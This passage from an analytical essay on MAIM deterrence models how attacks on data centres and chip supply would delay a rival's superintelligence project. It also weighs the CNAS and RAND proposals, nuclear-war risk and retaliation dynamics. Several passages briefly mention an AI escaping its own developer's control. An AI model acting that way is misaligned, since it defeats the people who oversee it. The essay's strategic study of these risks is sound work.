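These sums leave out better algorithms and the research that the lost chips would have done, but they show the same pattern as the full model. In that model, attacking the chip supply gives a peak delay nearly ten times as long as attacking data centres. Attacking the supply works best early, before the country has installed the chips it needs, but that is also when evidence of a dangerous project is scarcest. If the attacker hits both data centres and factories, the delay shrinks more slowly as the project nears its goal. To do much better, the attacker would have to keep destroying 90% of new chips every month.

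In the scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by at most three years. The author roughly estimates that attacks in general would cause a delay of one to five years. Even a single round of attacks would involve several dozen targets, many of them on the mainland of a nuclear-armed country.

The country under attack could also concentrate its surviving chips. In the model, the government can give nine-tenths of them to the leading developer, entirely for research. Suppose this developer starts with 20% of the country's chips and uses 37% of those to serve customers, the share assumed in the model. That leaves 12.6% of the national total for its research. If an attack destroys half the country's chips and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of the rest, its research will have 45% of the original total, more than three times what it had before. An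 attacker would have to destroy over 86% of the country's chips to leave the developer's research with fewer than it started with.

In the full model, this reallocation nearly offsets a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a lighter attack, the leading developer could have more compute than with no attack. A government could take over the chips before any attack, but it might lack the political will until one happens. The strike on Osirak similarly strengthened Saddam's determination to acquire nuclear weapons.

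True delays could be longer than the model suggests. Investors and insurers might abandon data centres, and a government might not replace all of their money. The model also assumes strong feedback between AI and AI research, which lets a developer make up for lost chips with better algorithms. If the feedback is weaker, losing chips would cause a longer delay.

Abecassis still seems right that an attack would delay a determined rival rather than deny it superintelligence. But a delay of a year or more could be valuable. It is longer than the six months Delaney used as his test of serious action, and Hendrycks and Khoja only want MAIM to hold until states can reach an agreement they can verify. The model's author doubts the time would be much use. A country that had just lost its data centres would probably move its best projects into hardened sites under military control, and it would have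 new reasons to distrust the attacker. Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors to its bombed sites supports this doubt.

### What CNAS recommended

American analysts have begun to discuss such attacks openly, though press coverage made one report sound more belligerent than its recommendations are. The report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It is by Jacob Stokes, who works there and was previously a national security official in the Obama administration. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, mocked it as a plan to bomb the competition. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, describes it as suggesting strikes.

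One of the report's nine recommendations is a rehearsal in which officials would work through the circumstances and methods of a possible American intervention against a Chinese AGI project. None of the nine is to carry out a strike. Stokes wants officials to consider measures ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and bombing, and to work out in advance what intelligence would justify the extreme ones. He discusses preventive strikes as an option, but according to the French news report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

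CNAS separately recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China develops it first. Theft suits AI better than uranium because a spy can end a rival's monopoly by copying a model's weights. But the rival keeps its copy, so a dangerous system would then exist in two places. Theft would therefore help a government that feared Chinese dominance, but not one that feared losing control of the AI.

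CNAS also cautions that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. It also warns that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable, in which case officials could rehearse a response to a moment that never clearly comes.

### Bombing a nuclear power's economy

Iraq's economy did not depend on Osirak, a research reactor, but data centres support financial systems and communications as well as AI. Axios reports that the Pentagon and other American security agencies have little spare capacity to replace lost data centres, particularly in wartime. If China bombed one to stop a recursion, American commanders might reasonably suspect that it was trying to cripple them before a larger war. Assad could pretend that Israel had hit nothing important, but no American president could do that after an attack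 that also shut down banks.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking Chinese data centres over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness". Mazarr, who had earlier criticised MAIM with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, thinks the threat is not credible. A target that doubts anyone would carry out the threat has little reason to hold back.

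A rough inequality shows what a believable threat would need. Let $H$ be the harm a government expects from its rival's superintelligence and $r$ the amount by which an attack reduces the chance of that harm. Let $W$ be the harm from a nuclear war and $q$ the chance that the attack starts one. Attacking makes sense only if

$$rH > qW$$

If the government thinks the two harms equally bad and puts the chance of nuclear war at 10%, the attack must make the feared outcome at least 10 percentage points less likely. A delay achieves that only if something happens during it, such as an agreement or a breakthrough in controlling AI. American officials faced a comparable choice in 1964 and chose not to attack China, even though it could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

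Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of war whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A government that believes its survival is at stake will consider sabotage even if its rivals have promised not to. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives them some support. In its game-theoretic model of the race, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. An equilibrium is an outcome that neither side can improve on by changing only its own behaviour. But when Root adds shared risks such as misuse and misaligned AI, conditions for cooperation can emerge.

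The reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from, but it does not show that threatening sabotage reduces it, since a frightened government could instead make itself harder to hurt.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which RAND published in April, draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War. A country whose missiles could ride out a first strike had less reason to launch them at the first alarm. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient in a similar way, and to develop defences against the new military capabilities that AI might give an adversary. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster however the AI race develops, while preserving as many options as possible for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

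Rideout would lower the stakes of being second, if defences could keep up with what a superintelligence might invent. Mazarr, who expects military uses to arrive slowly, would find it easier than Hendrycks to believe that they could. But resilience offers little protection against an AI that escapes its own developer. It also works against MAIM, which relies on data centres remaining vulnerable, because hardening a site against attack makes it harder for a rival to interrupt a recursion there.

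### Each side both attacker and target

Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons when it demanded that Iraq, Syria and Iran go without them. None of the three could make the same demand of Israel and bomb its arsenal if it refused. Under MAIM, if the United States threatened to sabotage a Chinese recursion, it would have to expect China to make the same threat in return. Those three cases lacked this reciprocity, so they offer little guidance on how it would work.

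A red line on AI recursion might be easier to accept than the one Iraq faced, because both rivals would have to observe it. Israel did not limit its own nuclear program in return for Iraq staying below the threshold for a bomb, whereas a country that gave up recursion under MAIM could expect its rival to do the same. The leader in AI would still give up more, because it would have the better chance of winning.

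Retaliation also changes what an attack could gain. A developer with a six-month lead that loses a year falls six months behind if its rival is unharmed. But if its government retaliates in kind and both countries lose 90% of their chips, the ratio between them stays the same. In the July model, China has about 14% of the world's AI compute at the start and 9% by the time of an attack. Such an exchange would therefore leave China just as far behind in compute. China would gain time, which would help if it mainly fears an AI that nobody can control, but much less if it fears American dominance.

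According to the model, a Chinese first strike would be almost infeasible. China would have to hit significantly more targets than the United States, with forces less able to operate far from home. Attacking the chip supply would hurt China too, since it depends heavily on imported Nvidia chips. These limits are a difficulty for MAIM, which needs the country that is behind to be able to threaten the leader.

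Two countries that both expect sabotage could also end up in a conflict that neither intended. If sabotage can look like an ordinary fault, a developer that lost an important training run to a bug might blame the rival, and its government might retaliate for an attack that never happened. The rival would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack on its own project and have to decide how to respond.
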